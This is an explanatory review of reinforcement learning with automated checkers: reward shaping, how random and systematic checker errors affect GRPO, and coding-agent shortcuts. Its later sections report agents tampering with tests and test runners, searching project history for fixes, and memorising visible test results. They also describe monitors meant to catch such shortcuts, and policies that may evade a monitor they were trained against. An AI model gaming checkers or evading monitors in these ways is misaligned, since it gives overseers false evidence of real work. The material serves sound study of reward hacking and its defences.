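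The same benchmark shows how much information a single pass-or-fail result can discard. Each project has 5 to 15 steps, and a model solves it only by passing every one. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps but completed the whole project in 18.5% of its attempts. All nine models failed every attempt at 38 of the projects. If a developer used these projects for training and rewarded only complete solutions, most groups of attempts would probably contain only failures.

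A reward for each completed step would be a reasonable compromise. A model that finished six steps of eight would earn more than one that finished none. Everything within a step would still have to work, so the model couldn't earn credit for scattered easy values. Most of the benchmark's checkers also retest earlier features, which makes it harder to pass a new step by breaking old work. Zeng and colleagues evaluated models on these steps but did not train on them, so their results don't show how well such a reward would work.

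### When extra reward is safe

In 1999, the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding potential-based rewards never changes which policies are best. These rewards, which would have removed the incentive to circle in CoastRunners, assign each situation s a value, or *potential*, Φ(s). A move from s to s′ earns a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Any other kind of bonus for individual moves will, in some task, make a worse policy earn the most reward.

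The proof sums the bonuses along a path. With γ = 1, they are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on, so every potential except the first and last cancels. If every finished attempt has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for all attempts at the same problem.

Suppose a policy writes a program in several drafts, and a draft's potential is the fraction of tests it passes. The first working draft passes half the tests and earns a bonus of +0.5. The next passes 90% and earns +0.4. When the policy submits that draft, the potential returns to 0, which gives a bonus of −0.9. The bonuses add up to 0, the same as for an empty file, so they reward progress between drafts without giving a failing program a net bonus.

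A fraction of tests paid at the end has no such final deduction. The near miss keeps its 0.9, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply, and the best policy can change. Suppose a policy can either write a simple program that always passes 90% of the tests, or try a proper algorithm that passes all of them half the time and crashes the other half:

| Choice | Average reward, pass or fail | Average reward, fraction of tests |
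|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 0 | 0.9 |
| Proper algorithm | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A pass-or-fail reward should lead the policy to try the proper algorithm, whereas the fractional reward should lead it to write the program that never fully works. If the policy could write a perfect program every time, both rewards would favour doing so. The two rewards favour different programs when it can't, which is exactly when developers want partial credit.

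Setlur and colleagues started from the same idea of shaping, but their update credits each step only with its own progress, not that of later steps, so the cancellation doesn't directly apply.

Potential-based bonuses wouldn't help ordinary GRPO either. GRPO gives each attempt a single total reward, and the bonuses would add the same amount to every total in the group, so subtracting the group's average would remove them. They can help only if the training method credits different parts of an attempt separately. From any point in an attempt, the remaining bonuses add up to the negative of the potential at that point. They therefore have the same effect as subtracting an estimate of success from the final reward, which PPO does with its value network.

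## Do checker errors slow learning or misdirect it?

A checker's mistakes can weaken the useful signal, so that the policy takes longer to reach the same skill, or they can steer the policy towards a worse result. Researchers have observed both effects. Which one occurs depends largely on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

### An equation for random errors

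*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how random checker errors affect GRPO. Suppose a checker rejects good attempts at a rate n (false negatives) and accepts bad ones at a rate f (false positives), regardless of the attempts' other features. Good attempts then earn 1 − n on average and bad ones earn f. Statisticians call the difference, J = 1 − n − f, *Youden's index*. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts good and bad attempts equally often, and negative for one that accepts bad attempts more often than good ones.

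GRPO subtracts the same group average from every reward, which leaves this difference unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation σ. The average advantage of good attempts is therefore J/σ higher than that of bad ones. Suppose half of 100 attempts are good, n is 30% and f is 20%, so J is 0.5:

| | Attempts | Accepted by a perfect checker | Average advantage | Accepted by the faulty checker | Average advantage |
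|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50 | 50 | +1.00 | 35 | +0.50 |
| Bad | 50 | 0 | −1.00 | 10 | −0.50 |

The perfect checker's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the gap is 1/0.5 = 2. The faulty checker's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.497, so the gap is 0.5/0.497, or about 1. With the faulty checker, the policy still moves in the right direction, but the push is about half as strong.

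Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for p, the probability that an attempt is bad. With a learning rate η, p changes at the rate −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)². One factor of p(1 − p) appears because GRPO learns by comparing good attempts with bad ones. The other appears because a small change in the network's outputs has little effect on a probability already near 0 or 1.

All the other terms are positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, bad attempts gradually disappear, however noisy the checker is. If J is 0, the policy doesn't improve on average, and if J is negative, it gets worse. Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors change the speed of learning but not the outcome.

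### How much slower?

Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. That fits the example above, but the delay grows as the policy improves. With a perfect checker, almost every reward eventually equals 1, so σ approaches 0, and dividing by it strengthens the last corrections. A checker that rejects 30% of good attempts keeps σ near 0.46 even when every attempt is good. By the equation, going from 50% to 90% good attempts takes about 2.4 times as many steps with this checker as with a perfect one, and going from 50% to 99% takes about five times as many. A run of ordinary length could therefore seem to have stopped improving when it is still improving slowly.

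The claim about the outcome also assumes that training doesn't penalise the policy for drifting from a reference copy, but GRPO often does. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, training settles where the reward's pull balances the reference model's. Random errors weaken the reward's pull, so they also lower the final accuracy.

To test the equation, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems without the penalty. They treated the test results as correct and flipped some of them at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems. After 1,410 steps, the averages over five runs were:

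| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training helped when J was positive and ruined the model when J was slightly negative, as the equation predicts. But Rad and colleagues ended the runs too early to show whether the noisier ones would have caught up.

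The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because their σ values differ. On a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, a checker that only makes false negatives gives few rewards, so σ is small and the gap J/σ is 1.55. A checker that only makes false positives accepts most attempts, so σ is larger and the gap is 0.68. The two figures swap on a problem that the policy solves 87% of the time. In this model, false positives do more harm than false negatives on hard problems, and less on easy ones.

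### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows the checker's error rates can adjust training to allow for them. Cai and colleagues derived two ways to do this. One, *backward correction*, replaces each reward r with (r − f)/(1 − n − f). With a false positive rate f of 10% and a false negative rate n of 20%, an accepted attempt gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A good attempt then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a bad one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, as with a perfect checker.

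Ordinary GRPO would undo this correction because its rescaling cancels any shift or stretch of the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the rescaling and use the corrected values directly in the update.

Their *forward correction* needs only the false negative rate, n. It gives accepted attempts a weight of n and rejected ones a weight of n − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Good attempts then have an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, while bad ones average 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Making bad attempts less likely makes good ones more likely, because the probabilities add up to 1. The forward correction also tolerates a poor estimate of the error rate better than the backward correction, which divides by 1 − n − f and so magnifies mistakes when a developer overestimates the rates.

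For real checker errors, Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate during training by sending some rejected answers to TinyV, the small model that rechecks rejections. The forward correction then raised the average scores of their four models by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. This gain is consistent with the equation, in which the average direction is already right when J is positive. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

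Another of Cai and colleagues' experiments is harder to reconcile with the equation. The false negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and the false positive rate was 20% for all of them. A fixed rule determined each error from the text, so the same solution to a problem always got the same verdict. J was at least 0.35 for every format, yet uncorrected training lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with either correction raised the score to more than 31%, although both corrections assume one error rate for all formats. It isn't clear why they worked so well.

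### Planting errors in an arithmetic checker

An error is *systematic* if it depends on a feature of the question or the attempt, such as format. The policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, so their rate changes during training, while the rate of random errors stays the same.

Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds on a task with exact answers, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers. A typical question is 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. A program can produce unlimited questions like this, so the policy never trained on the same one twice.

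They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 questions per step and four attempts at each. One checker was exact, and the others had planted errors. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions:

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
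| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three patterns. In a *delay*, the policy learns more slowly but ends up close to the accuracy it would have reached with the exact checker. Random errors had this effect, although OLMo's score of 80.0% was still more than 13 points below its exact-checker score within the 500 steps. In a *plateau*, accuracy rises and then stalls well below that level. In a *collapse*, the policy loses ability it already had.

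Systematic false negatives mostly caused delays, because the policy could learn to avoid them. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English didn't prevent learning, though it rejected nearly all right answers at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language-detection program. But if a checker rejected every answer to questions on some topic, the policy couldn't avoid the error or earn a reward, so it would learn nothing about that topic.

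Systematic false positives caused the plateaus and collapses. When the checker accepted answers that were nearly right, the policy soon gave such answers to almost every question. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer earned the reward, so GRPO had few differences in reward to work with, and learning stalled.

These patterns held across three repetitions of the main runs and in a shorter experiment with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But the task is narrow, and the researchers chose the errors.

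### Why "Certainly" and "python" ended differently

Each word guaranteed the reward, and the policy learned the style of answer in which that word normally appears, rather than just inserting it into its usual solutions. With "Certainly", the policy opened with "Certainly! Let's solve the arithmetic problem step by step" and then did the sum, usually correctly. With "python", it wrote Python-like code, which it couldn't run, and made up the output, giving −33.054 for the sum above.

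For example, suppose 10 of 100 attempts use Python and are all wrong, while the other 90 do the sum in words and 20 of them are right. The checker accepts all 10 Python attempts and the 20 right answers. Python attempts earn the reward every time, and the rest earn it only 22% of the time, so GRPO makes Python more common. If every attempt eventually uses Python, accuracy falls to zero.

Youden's index (J) doesn't indicate a problem here. The checker accepts every right answer and only 10 of the 80 wrong ones, so J is 0.875 at the start. J can't become negative later, because this checker never rejects a right answer. The equation from Rad and colleagues predicts steady improvement because it treats every wrong attempt as equally likely to be accepted.

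To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues defined the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. They calculate each attempt's advantage using the exact checker, then average it over the attempts that contain the trigger. A positive value means that attempts with the trigger tend to be better than others. They trained OLMo with about 60 different three-token phrases as triggers, including these four:

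| Phrase | How often it appeared before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus because they appear in ordinary correct working. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the policy learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as bad a sign but rarer. Correct solutions usually didn't contain it, so the policy learned to solve the problems before it discovered the trick.

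The same flaw can therefore ruin training for one model without affecting another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it. The damage also depends on how reliably the trick works. When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely, and at 50% the policy didn't adopt it. At that rate, correct arithmetic was probably the better way to earn reward.

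### A smaller error that did more harm

Egashira and colleagues also cut the range of accepted wrong answers in half, keeping only the part above the right answer or only the part below it. The resulting checker makes fewer mistakes on the same attempts, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and the policy's answers usually fall within 5 of it. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, all of these answers pass, and shifting them away from 100 would not increase the reward. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, about half of them fail, and the policy can get more reward by shifting its answers toward 105. Egashira and colleagues suggest that one-sided errors push the policy to overestimate or underestimate in this way.

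A developer who compared the two checkers' error rates before training would choose the more harmful checker, because its rate is lower. The error rate doesn't show which new behaviour would earn more reward.

### Occasional exact checks

Sometimes an exact check is possible but takes too many resources to run on every attempt. Egashira and colleagues tested using the exact checker on only some training steps. With the errors that had caused plateaus, using it on one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. With "python", training still collapsed when exact steps were rare, though a little more slowly. Exact checks on every second step prevented the collapse.

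In most of these runs, the policy kept using the trick but learned to combine it with a correct answer. The faulty checker then accepted every attempt, so its rewards provided no learning signal and all the useful learning came from the exact steps. The faulty checker still wasted computation but no longer did any damage.

### Why the studies disagree

Several other results seem to conflict. Egashira and colleagues report that Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found little loss of performance even when 40% of rewards were flipped at random. If right and wrong attempts are equally likely to be flipped, J is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the policy should still learn. The small loss is more surprising, because Rad and colleagues found that more than half of the improvement disappeared even at the higher J of 0.3. The two studies used different tasks and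 models, and a long run on easier problems would have more time to catch up.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested whether extra computation makes up for random checker errors. It trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school-level word problems with GRPO, added false positives and false negatives at controlled rates, and varied the number of attempts per problem. Adding attempts brought diminishing gains, and the models trained with errors still did worse than those trained without them.

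This result is evidence against the practical advice that developers can compensate for a noisy reward with more compute, but it doesn't refute the equation. Under the equation, compensating for the noise requires more updates. A larger group gives a more accurate estimate of the average update but doesn't change that average.

In the same experiments, false negatives did more harm than false positives, the opposite of what Rad and colleagues found. The difference in problem difficulty may explain this. Rad and colleagues' policy solved only about 13% of its problems at first, and under the equation, false positives do more harm in that range. School-level word problems are much easier, and under the equation, false negatives do more harm once a policy solves most of its problems.

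Unlike a random flip, a wrong reference answer recurs every time the question is used, so J for that question can't be positive. An average over all questions hides this. If 20% of the reference answers in a dataset are wrong, J could be about 0.8 overall, but the policy would still learn nothing useful from a fifth of the questions.

Egashira and colleagues also describe an experiment of this kind from Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). Replacing the reference answers with random ones made performance collapse, but replacing them with another language model's wrong answers only reduced the gains. Judging by Youden's index, we would expect the reverse, because a policy almost never matches a random answer but may well repeat a plausible mistake. Perhaps rewarding plausible wrong answers still reinforces some useful habits,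 such as completing most of the calculation.

### Training on a leaky test suite

All of these experiments used artificial errors. In an audit of programming tasks, Rajan had called for a direct comparison of the same model trained on weak tests and on repaired ones. Zhang (2026) made this comparison in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each.

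Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks. The reward for one version came from the original tests, and the reward for the other came from about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, and each version had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang *preregistered* the study, that is, fixed the main questions and the criteria for answering them before seeing the results.

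The weak tests made almost no difference to the policy's ability. On 292 new tasks, the version trained with the larger test suite scored 0.20 points higher, and the statistical upper limit on its lead was 0.75 points. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a lead below 1.5 points as acceptable. That limit is generous because training improved both versions by only about 1.6 to 2.9 points, so even a 0.75-point loss would be a substantial part of the gain.

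The policy did earn reward for wrong programs. Zhang reports that 8.82% of the rewarded attempts were false positives, though elsewhere the paper gives what seems to be the same share as about 15%. The number of false positives overstates the number of bugs because some of the generated tests were faulty. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false positives using a set of written rules and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong programs.

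These errors are systematic because the same wrong program passes the same tests every time, but the policy didn't learn to exploit them. The share of false positives was at its long-run level from the first steps. The untrained model already wrote programs with the same faults, and training only changed how often they appeared among the accepted ones, which Zhang calls *selection* rather than learning. On the task where errors were most persistent, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy hadn't converged on a single exploit.

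Zhang could predict where the errors would occur by drawing 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counting how many passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training. On tasks that Zhang used the count to flag as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

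GRPO treats wrong and right programs that both pass the checker alike, so the only pressure towards wrong code came from groups in which no right program passed. These groups made up 11.9% of those with at least one pass, and they had no measurable effect within 400 steps.

Two other small models showed the same pattern in where the errors occurred. Zhang also trained both for 800 steps. The share of false positives still didn't grow, although one experiment was too small to rule out a moderate increase. None of the models had more than 1.5 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to stronger policies.

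The contrast with "python" probably comes from how widely a trick works. That word earned the reward on every arithmetic question, so each success reinforced the same habit. A gap in the tests for one MBPP task lets particular wrong programs pass, but writing them doesn't help with the next task. The single bracket that fooled Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker was more like "python", because it worked on many questions.

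### When random rewards raise scores

Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that training with random rewards greatly improved some models' scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, even though those rewards had nothing to do with the models' answers.

Zhang attributes the gains from random rewards to a bias in GRPO's limit on changes to a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% either way. A token with a probability of 1% reaches its upper limit at 1.2%, and further upward pushes have no effect. A token at 90% can never reach its upper limit, which would be 108%, so every upward push takes effect. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit cancels some of the upward pushes on unlikely tokens. The policy therefore gradually becomes more likely to write what it already tended to write.

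That can raise a score considerably if the method the policy uses most often is a good one. Egashira and colleagues found that untrained Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% of the arithmetic questions right with ordinary sampling, but 53.3% with a setting that made it choose likely tokens more often. A random reward could produce some of the same effect by changing the model itself.

Contamination is another possible explanation. If the test problems were in a model's earlier training data, making the model more likely to give its first choice could bring out memorized answers. Zhang cites work showing that contamination and unequal comparisons have exaggerated some reported gains from this kind of training.

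Random rewards don't help every model on every task. Rad and colleagues' checker with J = 0, which was equivalent to tossing a coin for each attempt, improved Qwen2.5-3B's results on Python problems by only 0.6 points. But the possibility that random rewards help makes studies of noisy rewards harder to interpret. If a model can improve with no information about which answers are right, its improvement with 40% of the rewards flipped doesn't prove that it learned from the other 60%.

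AlphaZero could not have benefited in this way. If a coin toss decided every game, the average result from any position would equal a draw, so the network's estimates would not help the search choose between moves. AlphaZero also started with no skill to reinforce, whereas a language model's score may rise only because it uses its existing skill more consistently.

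## Do checkers fail more as models improve?

A checker's error rate depends on the attempts it receives, so the rate can change even if the checker stays the same. Developers usually measure the rate on attempts by one model at one time. Training then moves the policy towards whatever the checker accepts, including any wrong attempts.

Suppose a checker accepts 1% of a policy's ordinary wrong solutions but 90% of the wrong solutions that use a certain trick. If only 1% of the wrong solutions use the trick, the false positive rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 90%, or about 1.9%, and the trick accounts for almost half of the wrong solutions that pass. The trick passes far more often than the policy's other attempts, so GRPO makes it more common. If half of the wrong solutions eventually use it, the same checker's false positive rate rises to 45.5%.

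The policy may get better at the task at the same time:

| | Right solutions | Wrong solutions | Wrong solutions that pass | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 300 | 700 | 13 | 4% |
| Later | 700 | 300 | 137 | 16% |

In this example, the policy more than doubles its number of right solutions, but the share of rewards that go to wrong ones quadruples.

The rules of chess don't wear out like this. Whether a position is checkmate doesn't depend on how strong the players are, so the rules judge a grandmaster's win as correctly as a beginner's. AlphaZero's improvement during training could not make them less accurate. (A faulty game program, like the one for Q*bert, is another matter.)

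### Errors measured across models and over time

A model can also make a checker less accurate without using a trick, because a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on checker errors, cites a checker that works without a reference answer. The share of wrong attempts it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. It also rejected 49.0% of correct attempts on the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% on the easiest quarter. A checker could therefore make more errors of both kinds as a policy starts to solve harder problems. A reference answer should prevent many of these errors, because the checker can reject an answer of 75 when the reference is 77, however convincing the working is.

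The survey suggests that tests on fixed sets of attempts may understate how often a policy finds exploitable errors during training, but says that nobody has measured this directly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close, for language-model judges that grade answers against a list of criteria. At intervals during training, it took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and counted how many of those credits a panel of reference judges considered wrong.

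When a weak judge graded answers to medical questions during training, about 39% of newly credited criteria were credited wrongly at first, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end. Policies of three sizes showed the same pattern. The evaluation score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, while a policy trained with a stronger judge reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. The percentages cover only newly credited criteria, so they show what the policy was learning at each stage, not the judge's overall error rate.

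Developers can look for weaknesses before training by generating many unusual answers and running the checker on them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses this approach but warns that a false positive rate of zero applies only to the generated cases. The policy may later write an answer that wasn't among them, like the single bracket that Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker wrongly accepted. A rising reward doesn't rule out such errors either. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that the reward in its own training run measures success with the checking system, not necessarily progress on the original tasks.

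### Shortcuts in the Qwen experiments

The developers of Alibaba's Qwen models make a stronger claim. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, argues that reliably checking a coding agent's work has become harder than producing it. (A coding agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files.) The paper sets three requirements for a reward. *Scalability* means that it is cheap enough for training, *faithfulness* that it reflects what the user wants, and *robustness* that its verdicts hold up on unusual attempts and against a policy that is training to pass. According to the paper, most existing methods meet only two:

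| Method | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only in part | Relatively |
| Language-model judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review by human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The rules of chess meet all three for a program meant only to win. The paper's rating of unit tests as relatively robust seems too favorable given its own results.

The team trained a model called Qwen-Turbo on programming tasks built from merged fixes, much like those in SWE-bench. It had already removed later changes from each project's history, since these could reveal the fix, and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. An automated reviewer then went through the model's attempts and labelled seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed the tests:

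| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Writing the patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
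| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

The team takes the lower pass rates in the first five rows as a sign that its precautions had removed much of the benefit of those shortcuts. But the rates could also be lower because the model tampered more often when it was stuck. If it would otherwise have failed nearly all of those tasks, a 47% pass rate would be a large benefit. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so it could reinforce tampering even though tampering is correlated with lower success across all problems. The correlations are also all weak, at most 0.12 in magnitude.

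Retrieving an existing solution is harder to prevent because it depends on what the agent searches for. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that when OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a July test, they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked.

### A monitor that changes during training

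The Qwen Team responded with a monitor that examines the whole attempt, not just the finished patch. It records the commands the agent runs, the files it opens and how it uses the network, and penalises attempts that match a list of known shortcuts. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer examines a sample of recent attempts, focusing on those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If a new shortcut keeps appearing, the team adds it to the list.

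The team compared a training run that used this monitor with one that didn't. *Clean success* means passing the tests without triggering the monitor, and *hacked success* means passing them while triggering it:

| Benchmark | Clean success, no monitor | Clean success, monitor | Hacked success, no monitor | Hacked success, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% | 65.0% | 41.4% | 0.7% |
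| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% | 66.3% | 23.8% | 0.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% | 50.3% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% |

The ordinary pass rate, which counts both kinds of success, was 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it. A developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the unmonitored model, although shortcuts accounted for about 42% of its passes. Clean success in the unmonitored run fell sharply late in training, even though the ordinary pass rate could keep rising. Although the tests stayed the same, a pass became weaker evidence of legitimate work as training went on.

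The 0.56% figure probably understates the remaining shortcuts, because the policy was trained to avoid the same monitor that measured them. Any success from a shortcut the monitor missed would count as clean. The figures for the unmonitored model may overstate its dependence on shortcuts, since some of the flagged attempts might have succeeded without them. The 20-point gain in clean success is large, but an independent reviewer would give a better estimate.

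Updating the monitor also takes time. A new shortcut earns the full reward until the reviewer notices it and it has appeared often enough to go on the list. The reviewer may never find a shortcut that is rare or well hidden.

### Does every fixed reward stop working?

The paper's central conclusion is that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". Its experiments support only the narrower claim that one fixed reward, a set of unit tests, became misleading during training, and that adding a monitor prevented this. The main comparison is between an updated monitor and no monitor, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the updates. A good monitor that never changed might have done nearly as well.

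Another experiment in the same paper suggests that some fixed rewards last longer than others. The team trained a model to write web pages and tried several judges. Judges that looked at code and screenshots rewarded longer code, and the model wrote more and more of it. The *interactive judge* instead runs a planned series of actions, such as clicking buttons and filling in forms, and scores the results. With this judge, test scores were higher and code length stayed stable. The judge didn't need updating to resist this exploit, although a longer run might have uncovered others.

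In Zhang's experiment with leaky tests, false positives didn't become more common during training. This is also evidence against a strong version of the claim that checkers fail more as models improve, though a more capable policy might behave differently.

The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science. It implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program behaves in some specified way. This rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but it holds no matter how good the policy is, so it doesn't imply that a particular checker gets worse as policies improve.

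The paper calls reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of continued training on an imperfect reward, citing *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. That paper's theorem doesn't show that training will find a harmful policy, so the claim is best read as a forecast about coding agents. The forecast is plausible because these agents can take many kinds of action and their tests cover little of what users want.

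### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far code that passes its tests can fall short of its specification. The researchers gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents received a written specification and a set of visible tests, and repeatedly revised their code to pass more of them. The researchers then ran hidden tests on the final code.

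The visible tests cover one feature at a time, while the hidden ones combine features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A hidden test might use all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations to work, and for every task the researchers had a reference program that passed both sets of tests.

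The *gap* is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. Its parts worked separately, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had produced.

The researchers call any positive gap reward hacking, which is broader than the usual meaning. They found that deliberate exploits were rare and failures to combine features were much more common. In those cases, the agent may just have been unable to build the whole system.

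The researchers used scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as a rough measure of capability. Nearly all agents passed almost all of the visible tests, but weaker models had larger gaps, so the checker failed less for more capable models in this comparison. Even the strongest models had a gap. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had an average gap of 43 to 48 points, depending on how the system searched for better versions of its code.

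More revision often increased the gap instead. None of these systems changed the model's weights, but keeping the code that scores best on the visible tests applies a similar pressure. Asked to write a compiler for the C programming language, one agent produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a program that passed 97% of the visible tests by memorising their results, but none of the hidden ones. The search chose the second program because its visible score was higher.

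An earlier study, included as an appendix, measured this effect over 100 steps. Agents had to speed up small routines that run on graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the routine by itself, while the real goal was faster training of a complete AI model. The gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

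These results are consistent if capability and optimisation have opposite effects. A more capable model can build more of what the specification asks for, while longer optimisation gives any model more chances to find code that passes the tests without meeting the specification. Training with a checker increases both capability and optimisation, so whether the checker fails more depends on which effect is stronger.

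### Longer tasks and more tests

As models improve, developers also give them longer tasks. In *SpecBench*, the 90th-percentile gap across runs grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to interactions between features. Ten features form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so combinations multiply faster than tests of single features. The benchmark's design may also contribute, because its longest tasks have fewer tests per line of code. They average 54 visible tests, almost the same as the shortest tasks, but their reference programs are about nine times longer.

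To try to narrow the gap, the researchers added visible tests of combined features, including some about as difficult as the hidden tests, which they left unchanged. The results differed widely between tasks. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, apparently because passing the visible tests now required the features to work together. That task has only 11 hidden tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests.

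The gap widened by 25 points on the C compiler task but barely changed on several others. The researchers think the agent struggled on the compiler task to meet more demands at once in code whose parts depend heavily on one another. Better tests can show a model what to fix, but they can't help much if the model can't fix it.

Zhao and colleagues also examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed all of that suite, 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. The gap of 14.5 points was much smaller than the median of 55 for agents working alone. In almost all of the failures, the compiler accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. The well-known suite contained only valid programs, so it had never checked for this.

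A gap of zero wouldn't prove that a program is correct, since the hidden tests are also limited. Those tests could lose their value if developers used them for training.

### Can a model write the checker?

Keeping checkers up to date by hand takes a lot of work, and many new tasks have no checker at all. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has a coding agent write a checker for each task. The agent gets the task and the starting files, but no reference solution or previous attempts at the task. Veritas equips an ordinary coding agent with a list of the evidence that the checker will receive, a library of rules that a task might leave unstated, and nine principles for writing checkers.

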